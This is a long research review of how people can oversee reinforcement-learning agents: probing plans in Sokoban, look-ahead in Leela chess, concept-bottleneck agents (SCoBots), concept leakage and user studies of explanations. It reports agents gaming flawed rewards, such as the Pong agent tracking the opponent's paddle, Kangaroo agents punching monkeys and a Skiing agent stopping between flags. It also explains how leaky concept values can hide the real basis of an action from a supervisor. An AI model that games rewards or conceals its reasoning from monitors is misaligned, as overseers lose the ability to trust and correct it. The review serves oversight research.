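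The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the stored plan by 1.2. Without further training, the agent could then solve zigzag levels up to 25×25. It could also solve a 40×40 version of another level, which it had previously managed at 20×20 but not at 30×30. Larger factors sometimes made the activations chaotic and left the plan stuck in a loop. An engineer would also have to check that stronger weights do no harm on ordinary levels. Even so, this is how correction should work. The researchers traced a failure to its cause in the network and fixed it by changing the responsible part.

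### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela normally combines its neural network with a tree search, but the network alone plays very well, with a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the network looks ahead to future moves within a single pass from board to move.

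The researchers mainly used activation patching, which needs no probe. In this method, they alter a chess puzzle slightly so that a different move becomes best, and run the network on both versions. They then rerun it on the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the correct move becomes much less likely, the replaced activations contained something the network needed.

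As one would expect, the altered square mattered in the early layers and the best move's destination square mattered in the late ones. In the middle layers, however, the network often depended heavily on a square the player would reach only on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. A probe could identify this square with 92 per cent accuracy in layer 12. The network also has a component that often carries information from this future square to the destination of the immediate move.

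This is good evidence that the network uses information about later moves in the tested positions. However, the researchers dropped every puzzle that a much weaker network could solve and kept those with one clearly best line of play, so the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. Jenner also distinguishes look-ahead from search, which would require comparing several lines. A commenter on Jenner's account of the project objected that the network may simply recognise patterns that last several moves, as a player recognises a familiar mating attack. Patching alone can't easily rule this out, because a memorised pattern would also link the present move to a later one.

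In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves. The third still had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The fourth seems to be near the network's limit, since a probe identified it poorly, though better than in a random network. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it can consider more than one line.

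The effects varied greatly by puzzle type. Cruz measured them as reductions in the log odds of the correct move, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. The largest reduction from patching a single attention head (a component that moves information between squares) was 0.73, which would lower a move's probability from 50 to about 33 per cent. It occurred in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When all three moves led to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Telling an overseer that Leela looks a certain number of moves ahead would therefore be too simple, and an explanation that holds for one combination may fail for the next.

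### Tracing a missed checkmate through sparse features

Both probing and patching require researchers to guess what to look for. Researchers can instead use a second network to find recurring patterns in the activations, then work out what the patterns mean. Examining single units is a poor way to find these patterns because a network represents more features than it has units.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations x as a few active features from a large dictionary. One common version computes

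z = TopK(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D z + b_D.

The encoder weights W_E give every feature a value, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder weights W_D then rebuild the activations from the remaining features. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few features may be active at once, each tends to stand for something more specific than a single unit does. A transcoder works the same way, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output instead of its input, so it can replace the layer when researchers trace a computation.

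In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Leela, and similar sparse layers for its attention heads, on activations from 12.5 million positions (800 million squares). Three chess players then rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own units.

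To explain a move, the researchers remove one active feature at a time and record how the move's probability and the later features change. They call the most influential features, linked by their effects on each other, a reasoning pathway. Their main example is a position in which White's queen, protected by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and slightly preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent.

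| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the bishop's influence on h7 in three attention features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those three features | 0.7% |
| Copy a feature for "defended by the enemy rook" to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The first three edits make sense to a chess player, because the checkmate depends on the bishop and would fail if the rook defended h7. The effect of the pawn on g2 is much stranger. That pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate, yet removing either the pawn or the feature that detects it makes the network find the right move.

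Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network overrate defensive considerations. They trace this through later features for a queen exchange and a threat from the enemy rook. But editing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, and editing the rook feature lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2. Both changes are small compared with the rise of about 62 points that these features are meant to explain. There is strong evidence that the pawn feature causes the error, but the explanation of how it does so is still mostly a hypothesis.

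### What an overseer could do with this

The Sokoban results are the most promising for monitoring because they let a person see a plan before the agent carries it out. In the 2024 study, a probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. However, the researchers left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming and moves are often most dangerous.

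The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which reduces its reward and looks like a malfunction. But its decoded plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and making the agent wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to walk around while its plan was incomplete, so a supervisor who took the circling for a fault and intervened would have been mistaken.

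Predicting a failure is more demanding, and there are few examples. Lin and colleagues began with a checkmate they already knew the network had underrated. Taufeeque and colleagues explained the zigzag failures a year after finding them. Bush and colleagues came closer. They reasoned that an agent that extends its plan square by square should need more time for longer corridors, and built levels to test this. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 4, two for length 10 and three for length 14. Without extra steps, it failed every level with the longest corridors. They predicted where the agent would fail, though someone who knew only that waiting helps might have thought of the same test.

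The 2025 Sokoban paper contains another successful prediction. The researchers inferred from the way paths grow that the agent picks whichever route connects first, even if it is longer. To test this, they planted two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent completed and chose the longer one. Its reward had penalised every step, so the agent, like the CoinRun agent, had learned a substitute for what its designers wanted. The substitute usually selects the shorter route anyway, because a shorter route normally connects sooner.

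All of this took a great deal of expert work. Jenner, who had no previous experience in interpretability, worked full-time on the look-ahead project for three to four months and concluded that the team had not made much progress in understanding how Leela works. Computing power was not the main obstacle, since Cruz's follow-up needed two days on a single consumer graphics card. The Sokoban researchers labelled 96 channels by hand, then wrote an automatic method for their other networks that recovered the hand-labelled movement channels with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that language models still struggled to interpret chess features reliably, and that people could not interpret some features either.

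It is also unclear whether the methods scale to larger networks. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, and the version of Leela that Cruz studied has about 109 million. Researchers have something like a description of the whole algorithm for the Sokoban network, but for Leela they have only explanations of particular positions and types of puzzle.

A finding may not hold even within one network when its settings change. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the desired playing strength as an input. Raising that input from 700 to 2,500 rating points, without changing any weights, moved the computation behind forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. A monitor that watched only the component identified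 at one setting could miss part of the computation at another.

Jenner judged the look-ahead results interesting as science but "only mildly useful for AI safety", partly because a vague picture of a network's algorithm has no obvious use in itself and probes might find the safety-relevant parts more easily. Jenner also thought it unlikely that Leela contains an explicit goal that someone could find and replace. Jenner's assessment seems right for the look-ahead study, which gave an overseer nothing to act on. It fits the later Sokoban work less well, because there the researchers identified what the agent's preference for short routes consists of and repaired a failure by changing the weights. However, that network was small and stored its plan square by square on a map of the board, and few controllers will be as easy to interpret.

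## Can an agent be built to decide through named concepts?

Instead of searching a trained network for concepts, as researchers did with Sokoban and chess, engineers can choose the concepts first and build an agent that has to decide through them. Such an agent has a concept bottleneck, which splits the policy into two functions:

c = g(s) and a = f(c).

The function g turns what the agent observes, s, into a list of concept values, c. The function f computes the action, a, from this list alone. In a driving policy, the list might include "the light ahead is red" and "the gap to the next car is 12 metres".

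Because f has no other input, a person can see everything the action is based on. If g labels a red light "green", a supervisor can change the value to "red", and f will compute a new action. This is like the interventions in Sokoban, except that nobody has to work out which activations to change. After a bad action, engineers can check whether g got a concept wrong or f responded badly to correct values.

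### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots for Pong and eight other Atari games. A SCoBot reaches a decision in three steps:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size.
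2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle.
3. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, turns these values into an action.

In one state of the game Skiing, the tree chose "right" because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network to choose actions from the concepts, then fitted a tree to imitate it. The tree then plays the game itself, so its tests are the actual reasons for its moves.

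When the researchers followed the tree's path in a Pong position, they found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball. They then noticed that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

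To test this, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. SCoBots and ordinary deep agents, which work directly from images, both fell to about the level of random play. This test alone might not be conclusive, because hiding an object also makes the input unfamiliar. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but behaves differently, for instance by standing still after it returns the ball.

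Heat maps of the deep agents had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. A heat map shows that an object matters but not how the agent uses it, whereas the tree showed which relation led to the move.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects, so the agent had to learn to use the ball. The new agent scored 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, the original Pong agent had learned a substitute that worked throughout training, but in this case a person could find the substitute by reading the policy.

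That person still had to recognise it as a mistake. Watching the opponent is sensible in many games, and the tree does not show which relations are good reasons for a decision.

### Scores on nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent on 20 million frames and averaged the scores over three training runs. "Guided" SCoBots use only the concepts the researchers considered important for the game.

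| Game | SCoBot with all concepts | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
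| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The researchers conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents. That is roughly right when counting only the better SCoBot for each game, but guidance can hurt performance, as it did in Boxing. The deep agents are also weaker here than they can be. The same kind of agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo on an older version of the Atari software. The newer version is harder, partly because it repeats the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, so the scores are not directly comparable.

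In Kangaroo and Skiing, the guided agents were given extra rewards. In Kangaroo, the player must climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and the other agents learned to do that. Delfosse and colleagues used the position concepts to add a reward for moving towards the baby, and the guided agent then completed the level. In Skiing, they first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags, so they had to add a second reward for speed. Readable concepts make it easier to write a new reward, but that reward can still encourage the wrong behaviour.

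SCoBots also cope better than other agents when a game changes. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, most of them simplifications, such as a version of Freeway in which the cars stand still. Every type of agent did worse than in the original games, but SCoBots' performance fell the least, by about 20 per cent. The 128 people who played 15 of the games and one variation of each adapted far better than the agents.

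### Recognising the objects

For all the SCoBot results in the table, software called OCAtari read the objects from the game's memory and supplied them to the agents, so the agents did not have to recognise anything. The scores therefore show how well f can work with nearly perfect concepts, but an agent that drives a car would have to get its concepts from a camera.

Delfosse and colleagues simulated imperfect object detection by hiding 5 per cent of the objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels at random. Agents with a neural network in place of the tree still performed well in every game except Kangaroo. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, trained a detector to find the objects in the images and replaced the decision tree with if-then rules. For each game, the table gives the results for the version that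 did best with detected objects and rules.

| Source of objects | How the agent chooses actions | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Detector | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Detector | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| None (ordinary deep agent) | Neural network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Boxing, most of the drop in performance came from recognising the objects. In Pong, the complete system nearly matched the deep agent, but the other three versions with detected objects and rules lost on average to the game's built-in opponent. Each score comes from only five games.

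In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the skier. An overseer looking at the concept values would then see a tree's position labelled "player". The explanation would match f's input but be wrong about the game, so someone has to measure the concepts' accuracy before relying on them.

### Correcting concepts during play

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues tested whether correcting the values helps. Two teams of robots played a version of tag in which attackers tried to reach a goal and defenders tried to tag them first. The defenders' policy had to predict five concepts: whether an opponent was in range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and each opponent's orientation and position.

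The researchers trained the policy in simulation, where teams of two defenders won 83 per cent of their games, compared with 19 per cent for a policy without concepts. When they transferred it to real robots, which moved differently, its win rate fell to 25 per cent. The policy without concepts won 35 per cent on the robots, mostly by driving in circles and constantly trying to tag.

A program with access to the correct concept values then corrected the mistakes at every step. It took the place of a human expert, so the results show what perfect, instant corrections could achieve. A person could hardly correct several numbers per robot many times a minute.

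| Concepts corrected | Games won in simulation | Games won with real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 84% | 95% |
| All except orientation and position | 84% | 20% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
| Only orientation and position | 78% | 80% |

The 95 per cent is impressive because nobody retrained the policy. The result also shows that f still worked on the real robots and that the fault lay in g, which was giving f bad values, especially for orientation and position. With an ordinary network, engineers would have found it much harder to tell which part had failed.

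Correcting four concepts on the robots gave a lower win rate than correcting two. Zabounidis and colleagues found that correcting the range and the target without the strategy made the policy predict the strategy less accurately. They also saw that robots with only their orientation and position corrected collided more often with opponents, which made the opponents easier to tag. But the main robot results come from 20 games per policy. If the results for corrected concepts do too, the gap between 60 and 80 per cent is only four games and could be chance. The simulated results also suggest that correcting only some concepts can hurt, since correcting only orientation and position gave a slightly lower win rate than correcting nothing.

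Partial corrections may well do harm. During training, f learns to respond to the combinations of values that g produces, including g's typical errors. An overseer who corrects one value may create a combination that did not occur in training. Engineers should therefore test partial corrections before they let an overseer make them.

Overwriting concepts also helps show how a policy uses them. When Zabounidis and colleagues forced the range concept to "in range", the robots tried to tag far more often, as expected. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* used similar interventions to detect whether agents had learned to coordinate.

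### Fewer labels and better-chosen concepts

To train g, someone has to label observations with the right concept values. A reinforcement-learned agent may need millions of frames, and its behaviour changes as it learns, so labels from early in training may not cover the situations it reaches later. LICORICE, a training method published in 2025, reduces the labelling in three ways. It alternates between training the concepts and training the policy, so that new labels reflect the agent's current behaviour. It avoids labelling nearly identical neighbouring frames. It also uses active learning to request labels for the frames likely to improve the concept predictor most.

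Engineers also have to decide which concepts to include. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice. They treat a concept as relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that call for different actions. Suppose an agent moves around a ring of four numbered cells and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on cell 1 or 3, and nothing on cell 2 or 4. It should stay on odd cells and move off even ones, so it needs only the concept "the number is even". The concept "the number is divisible by 3" would give cells 1, 2 and 4 the same value, although the agent should stay on cell 1 and leave cells 2 and 4.

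To compare larger sets of concepts, the algorithm measures how different two states are by

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

where the maximum is over all actions a, and Q is the action-value from a policy that engineers have already trained. It then looks for a limited number of concepts that leave as little total difference as possible between the states they fail to separate.

Raman and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose. If no two states with the same concept values differ by more than ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less. This guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 2,000, but an agent that earned 1 at every step would collect only 100 in total.

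The experiments are more encouraging. Raman and colleagues let the agent use a quarter of the available concepts and compared their algorithm for choosing them with simpler methods. With perfect concept values, the algorithm did best in four of five tasks. Its reward was 159 per cent higher than the best alternative's in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 44 per cent higher in a simulation of insulin dosing. It did poorly in Pong with perfect values but well with values predicted from images. When the researchers corrected a random half of the concepts during play, agents using the algorithm's concepts earned the most reward in all four tasks tested, though the margin in Boxing was only 0.5 per cent.

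However, the algorithm selects concepts useful for earning reward, which may not be the ones a person would consider good reasons. The candidate concepts for Pong included the height of the opponent's paddle. This separates most situations almost as well as the height of the ball does, so the algorithm's selection criterion does not rule it out.

Engineers can distill a good but opaque policy into a concept-based one by training a new policy to imitate it. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) takes this approach. It lets engineers train the original policy without restrictions, but the copy may play worse. When Grandien and colleagues turned a Pong network into rules without first removing irrelevant concepts, the average score fell from 17.4 to 4.8, even with object data read from the game's memory. If engineers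 therefore keep the original in control, the copy explains the agent's actions only to the extent that the two policies agree.

### An agent trained to highlight what people expect

*Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a bottleneck with a heat map. Its method, Concept-PPO, divides each frame into small patches, masks those that seem irrelevant and assigns the rest to concepts such as "ball" or "enemy". People label a limited number of frames in advance. A second network learns from these labels and supervises the agent throughout training, so nobody has to label frames while the agent plays.

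Concept-PPO scored higher than an ordinary deep agent in five of six Atari games. In BattleZone, it averaged 28,200 points against 17,000. The exception was Pong, where it scored 20.2 against 20.6. Each score is an average of only five plays, and the scores in Assault varied so much that the advantage there may not be real. Still, using concepts did not seem to lower scores much.

Ji and colleagues then showed 30 people videos of three games with explanations from Concept-PPO and three older methods. They asked which objects mattered in the game and which the agent seemed to focus on. To measure agreement, they divided the number of objects that most participants chose for both questions by the number that most chose for at least one. Concept-PPO scored 1 in Pong and Space Invaders and 0.67 in BattleZone, where 75 per cent of participants considered the cross hair important but the researchers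 had not trained the agent to highlight it. In each game, more than 70 per cent of participants preferred Concept-PPO's explanations.

Participants thought the agent highlighted important objects, but this is weak evidence that the explanations help with oversight, because the agent had been trained to highlight objects that people consider important. The researchers did not ask participants to predict the agent's next move or to find a faulty agent. In Pong, the explanation shown to participants highlighted the ball and both paddles, as did the heat maps of the agents that had been following the opponent.

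### When a concept value carries extra information

A bottleneck makes an agent readable only if the concept values mean what their names suggest. Suppose a driving policy gives "obstacle ahead" a value of 0.91 when the left lane is free and 0.97 when it is not. A supervisor would read both as "yes", but the part of the policy that maps concepts to actions can use the difference to decide whether to swerve, a problem researchers call leakage.

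Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information. If C is the true label of a concept, Ĉ is the value the model computes for it and Y is the right final answer, information about the task leaks when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

A concept's computed value reveals more about the answer than its label does. The value can also leak information about other concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image classifier that stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it recognise the person as male. Leakage doesn't lower a model's score, so it is easy to miss.

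Concept-PPO probably leaks in this way. According to the equations that Ji and colleagues give, the score of each action is a sum over the concepts,

β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + …,

where m₁ is the average weight of the first concept across the frame, and β₁ is a number that stays fixed after training. The frame can therefore affect the action only through these averages. A Pong agent has to know where the ball is, so at least one average must vary with the ball's position and not just with how much the agent relies on a concept. The weights faithfully reflect the computation, but an overseer who reads them as "how much the ball matters" will miss the information that determines the move.

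Researchers can detect leakage by shuffling the concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that gives every image the concept labels of another image and then retrains the model. The labels then contain no information about the right answer, so a model that still answers well must be passing that information through its concept values in some other way. In the paper's tests, one popular type of model leaked strongly, while the paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage. These models were image classifiers, and a similar test for agents would require retraining each one.

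Engineers can also round every concept value to "yes" or "no", which would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses this remedy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains even after rounding, presumably because a model can give wrong answers in a pattern that f learns to interpret. Training g separately from f should also help, because g would then not be rewarded for passing on hints about the action.

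SCoBots that take their objects from the game's memory avoid leakage, because fixed formulas compute the relations, so a value labelled as a distance contains only that distance. But they still learned the Pong shortcut. The height of the opponent's paddle was accurate and carries information about the ball, so a test for leakage would have found nothing wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. People can rarely list every concept a task requires, and a model that uses only an incomplete list will perform badly. A model that leaks can still respond well when people correct its concepts, if it was trained to give good answers after such corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when concepts are missing, no model can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks.

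For oversight, however, the way a model fails matters. A strict bottleneck with a missing concept scores badly, so its designers will notice, whereas a leaky one may score well while the reason for its action remains hidden. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts as a legitimate concern that leakage can make corrections much less effective when conditions differ from those in training. An overseer is most likely to need corrections in those conditions.

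### Missing concepts and oversized trees

When Zabounidis and colleagues left out important concepts, orientation and position, the simulated win rate for their teams of two robots fell from 83 to 23 per cent. They then added a residual layer, an extra channel that passes unnamed information to f. This raised the win rate to 51 per cent on average, though it varied widely between training runs. But a supervisor can't read or correct the residual. On the real robots, this version won 10 per cent of its games, and none after the program had corrected its named concepts.

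Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own list. SCoBots describe objects and the relations between them, which is not enough for a game such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to navigate a maze.

An agent can also discover its own concepts, leaving people to work out afterwards what they mean. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) does this for teams of agents in a combat game. Forcing one of three discovered concepts to a fixed value reduced the win rate from 100 per cent to between 0 and 70 per cent, depending on the concept and the value. This shows that the agents depend on these values, but an overseer still wouldn't know what they stand for. *Prism* (2026) reports that adding a bottleneck to a Go-playing agent did not measurably reduce its performance. When the researchers played random moves wherever a concept labelled C16 was active (15.4 per cent of positions), the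 agent's win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100 to 51.8 per cent. That many random moves would probably hurt any Go player, so the drop is better evidence of the importance of those positions than of the meaning of C16.

Even if the list of concepts is complete and each one is well defined, f can be too large to read. A decision tree ten tests deep can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints. A person can follow the ten tests behind one move, which gives a local explanation, but would struggle to review the whole tree before approving the agent.

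Well-chosen relations help keep a tree small. Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at ten different heights. With the vertical distance between them as a concept, a tree can check whether the ball is above the paddle in a single test. If it has only the two heights, it needs at least 19 endpoints to cover every combination correctly. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, their tree-based agents did worse in six of the nine games. Their neural-network agents were noticeably worse only in Seaquest, since a network can compute the relations itself.

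Using fewer concepts also makes a policy easier to read, but it can limit the agent's performance. On a scale where the best CartPole agent scores 100, Raman and colleagues' agents scored at most 38 with two concepts. With three concepts that were 95 per cent accurate, they reached 77.

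## Do explanations help people judge an agent correctly?

Even a readable explanation, such as a short decision tree over named concepts, helps an overseer only if they can work out from it what the agent will do. Researchers can test this by giving people an explanation and a task, but few do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), only 16 of which included a user study.

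### Ratings or performance

Researchers often ask participants in user studies what they think of the explanations. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants rated whether the explanations helped them understand what the agents were doing and whether they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves. Someone can feel able to anticipate a move and still get it wrong. The 30 people who compared Concept-PPO's explanations with older ones also gave only their impressions.

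Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings reveal users' opinions but not whether an explanation serves its purpose. They want researchers to measure what people can do with it. For people who have to debug an agent, they propose four tasks:

| Task | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Easy to check | Sometimes easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term behaviour |
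| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Easy to score, and tests understanding of the whole policy | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Predict the agent's next sub-goal | Useful when a task takes hundreds of actions | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Say what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Easy to check | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

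Predicting the next action is closest to monitoring, identifying the goal to approval, and saying what would change the action to correction.

Gyevnar and Towers would keep the ratings as a supplement. People may not use an explanation they dislike, and researchers can compare confidence with accuracy to detect explanations that leave people confidently wrong. They also recommend a condition with no explanation, since people may do well by guessing or using common sense. *ReShap* (2026) uses both kinds of measure, asking participants to work out an agent's action from a readable policy and, separately, to rate their trust in the agent.

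*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that the effects of explanations vary widely and can even run counter to objective performance. In one experiment it describes, people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations looked implausible.

### Which goal is Ms. Pac-Man pursuing?

Towers and colleagues put the goal task into practice with the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. After eating an energy pill, the player can eat the ghosts too for a short time. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward:

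- for eating dots;
- for eating energy pills and ghosts;
- for staying alive;
- for losing a life as quickly as possible.

They included the last goal to test whether people can recognise behaviour that seems irrational to them, which an overseer may well have to do.

One hundred people recruited online saw positions from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision there, and chose the agent's goal from the list. There were four types of explanation. The first was a video of the agent playing on from a similar position during its training. The second was a forecast, in words and a graph, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence describing the agent's next action, and the fourth was a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action. Each person answered four questions about each type, which gave 400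 answers per type. Guessing would give the right answer 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

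Only the video beat guessing for all four goals. Even with the video, when the agent's goal was to eat dots, participants answered "energy pills and ghosts" 46 times and gave the correct answer only 41 times. The reward forecast did well for just one goal, losing a life, which participants identified 50.5 per cent of the time. The agent with that goal was the only one with negative rewards, so they could identify it by the minus sign. The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour, which an overseer could obtain without looking inside the network.

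Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. It was somewhat informative for the videos, but participants who felt "very confident" after reading a description of the next action were right only 21 per cent of the time. They also rated these descriptions almost as highly for understanding as the videos. This may be because a statement that the agent will move left is easy to understand, even though it gives little information about why.

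With saliency maps, like the heat maps of the Pong agents, viewers have to work out the agent's reason themselves. If a ghost lights up, the agent may be fleeing from it, hunting it or trying to run into it, and people will probably choose whichever makes sense for a human player. Towers and colleagues argue that a saliency map can only work if the objects that matter to the network for a given goal are the same ones that people think matter. Otherwise, people will consistently pick the wrong goal. With saliency maps, the most common answer was indeed wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people answered 37 times out of 100 that it wanted to eat dots.

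However, random guessing would produce four wrong favourites about a third of the time, since (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32, and a score of 22.5 per cent is not clearly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The study is therefore better evidence that saliency maps didn't help than that they did harm.

People seem to think about agents in terms of goals. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) analysed 363 explanations that people wrote while learning a robot's policy. Most referred to features of the environment, their costs and the trade-offs between them, which suggests that people were trying to infer the robot's reward. If so, they need information that distinguishes one reward from another, and a map of important objects often doesn't provide it.

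None of the four types was a concept explanation, so these results don't show that concepts would fail too. The study also had no condition without an explanation, although Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a description of the next action can serve as that baseline. The participants were members of the public who typically spent 14 minutes on the whole survey, and several said they found the survey or the explanations confusing. An engineer with a week to examine one agent might do much better. Still, Towers and colleagues point to two earlier studies, using different tasks, in which participants also performed poorly but were highly confident.

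### Can people check a policy written as rules?

Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must be true and when. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that described it as interpretable or made similar claims, but none had tested this on people other than the authors. Many researchers expect explicit rules like these to be the easiest kind of policy to oversee, because every term has a defined meaning and nothing is hidden in a network.

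Signal temporal logic, or STL, has an operator G for "at every step in this interval" and an operator F for "at some step in this interval". Suppose a robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home within 20 steps, and someone writes

F[0,20](at the flag) and F[0,20](at home).

These rules allow a bad plan, even though they seem right and the most obvious plan that satisfies them wins. If the robot starts at home, it has already met the second condition, so it could walk to the flag and stay there. A reviewer can reject the rules after finding one bad plan, but has to consider every plan they allow before approving them.

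Siu and colleagues gave 62 people this kind of task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. Each participant judged 30 sets of rules and chose one of three answers: every permitted plan wins, no plan can satisfy the rules, or some permitted plans lose. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a participant who approved every rule set without reading it would have scored 50 per cent. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text.

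Participants also approved rules more often than they rejected them, even when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) did only slightly better than the rest. They were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong.

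The researchers decline to apply these figures to the validation of real robots. Their participants were new to the task, did not know how often such rules are sound, and lost only a small bonus if they missed a fault. On the other hand, real rules would be longer than those in the experiment, which Siu told MIT News (2023) were no more than a paragraph of text.

The researchers also wrote the rules as limits on a robot's plans instead of extracting them from a trained agent. The experiment therefore tests how well people can check rules, but not whether the rules match a network. The participants' task resembles reviewing a SCoBot's whole decision tree before approval, which is much harder than following one path through the tree to explain a single move.

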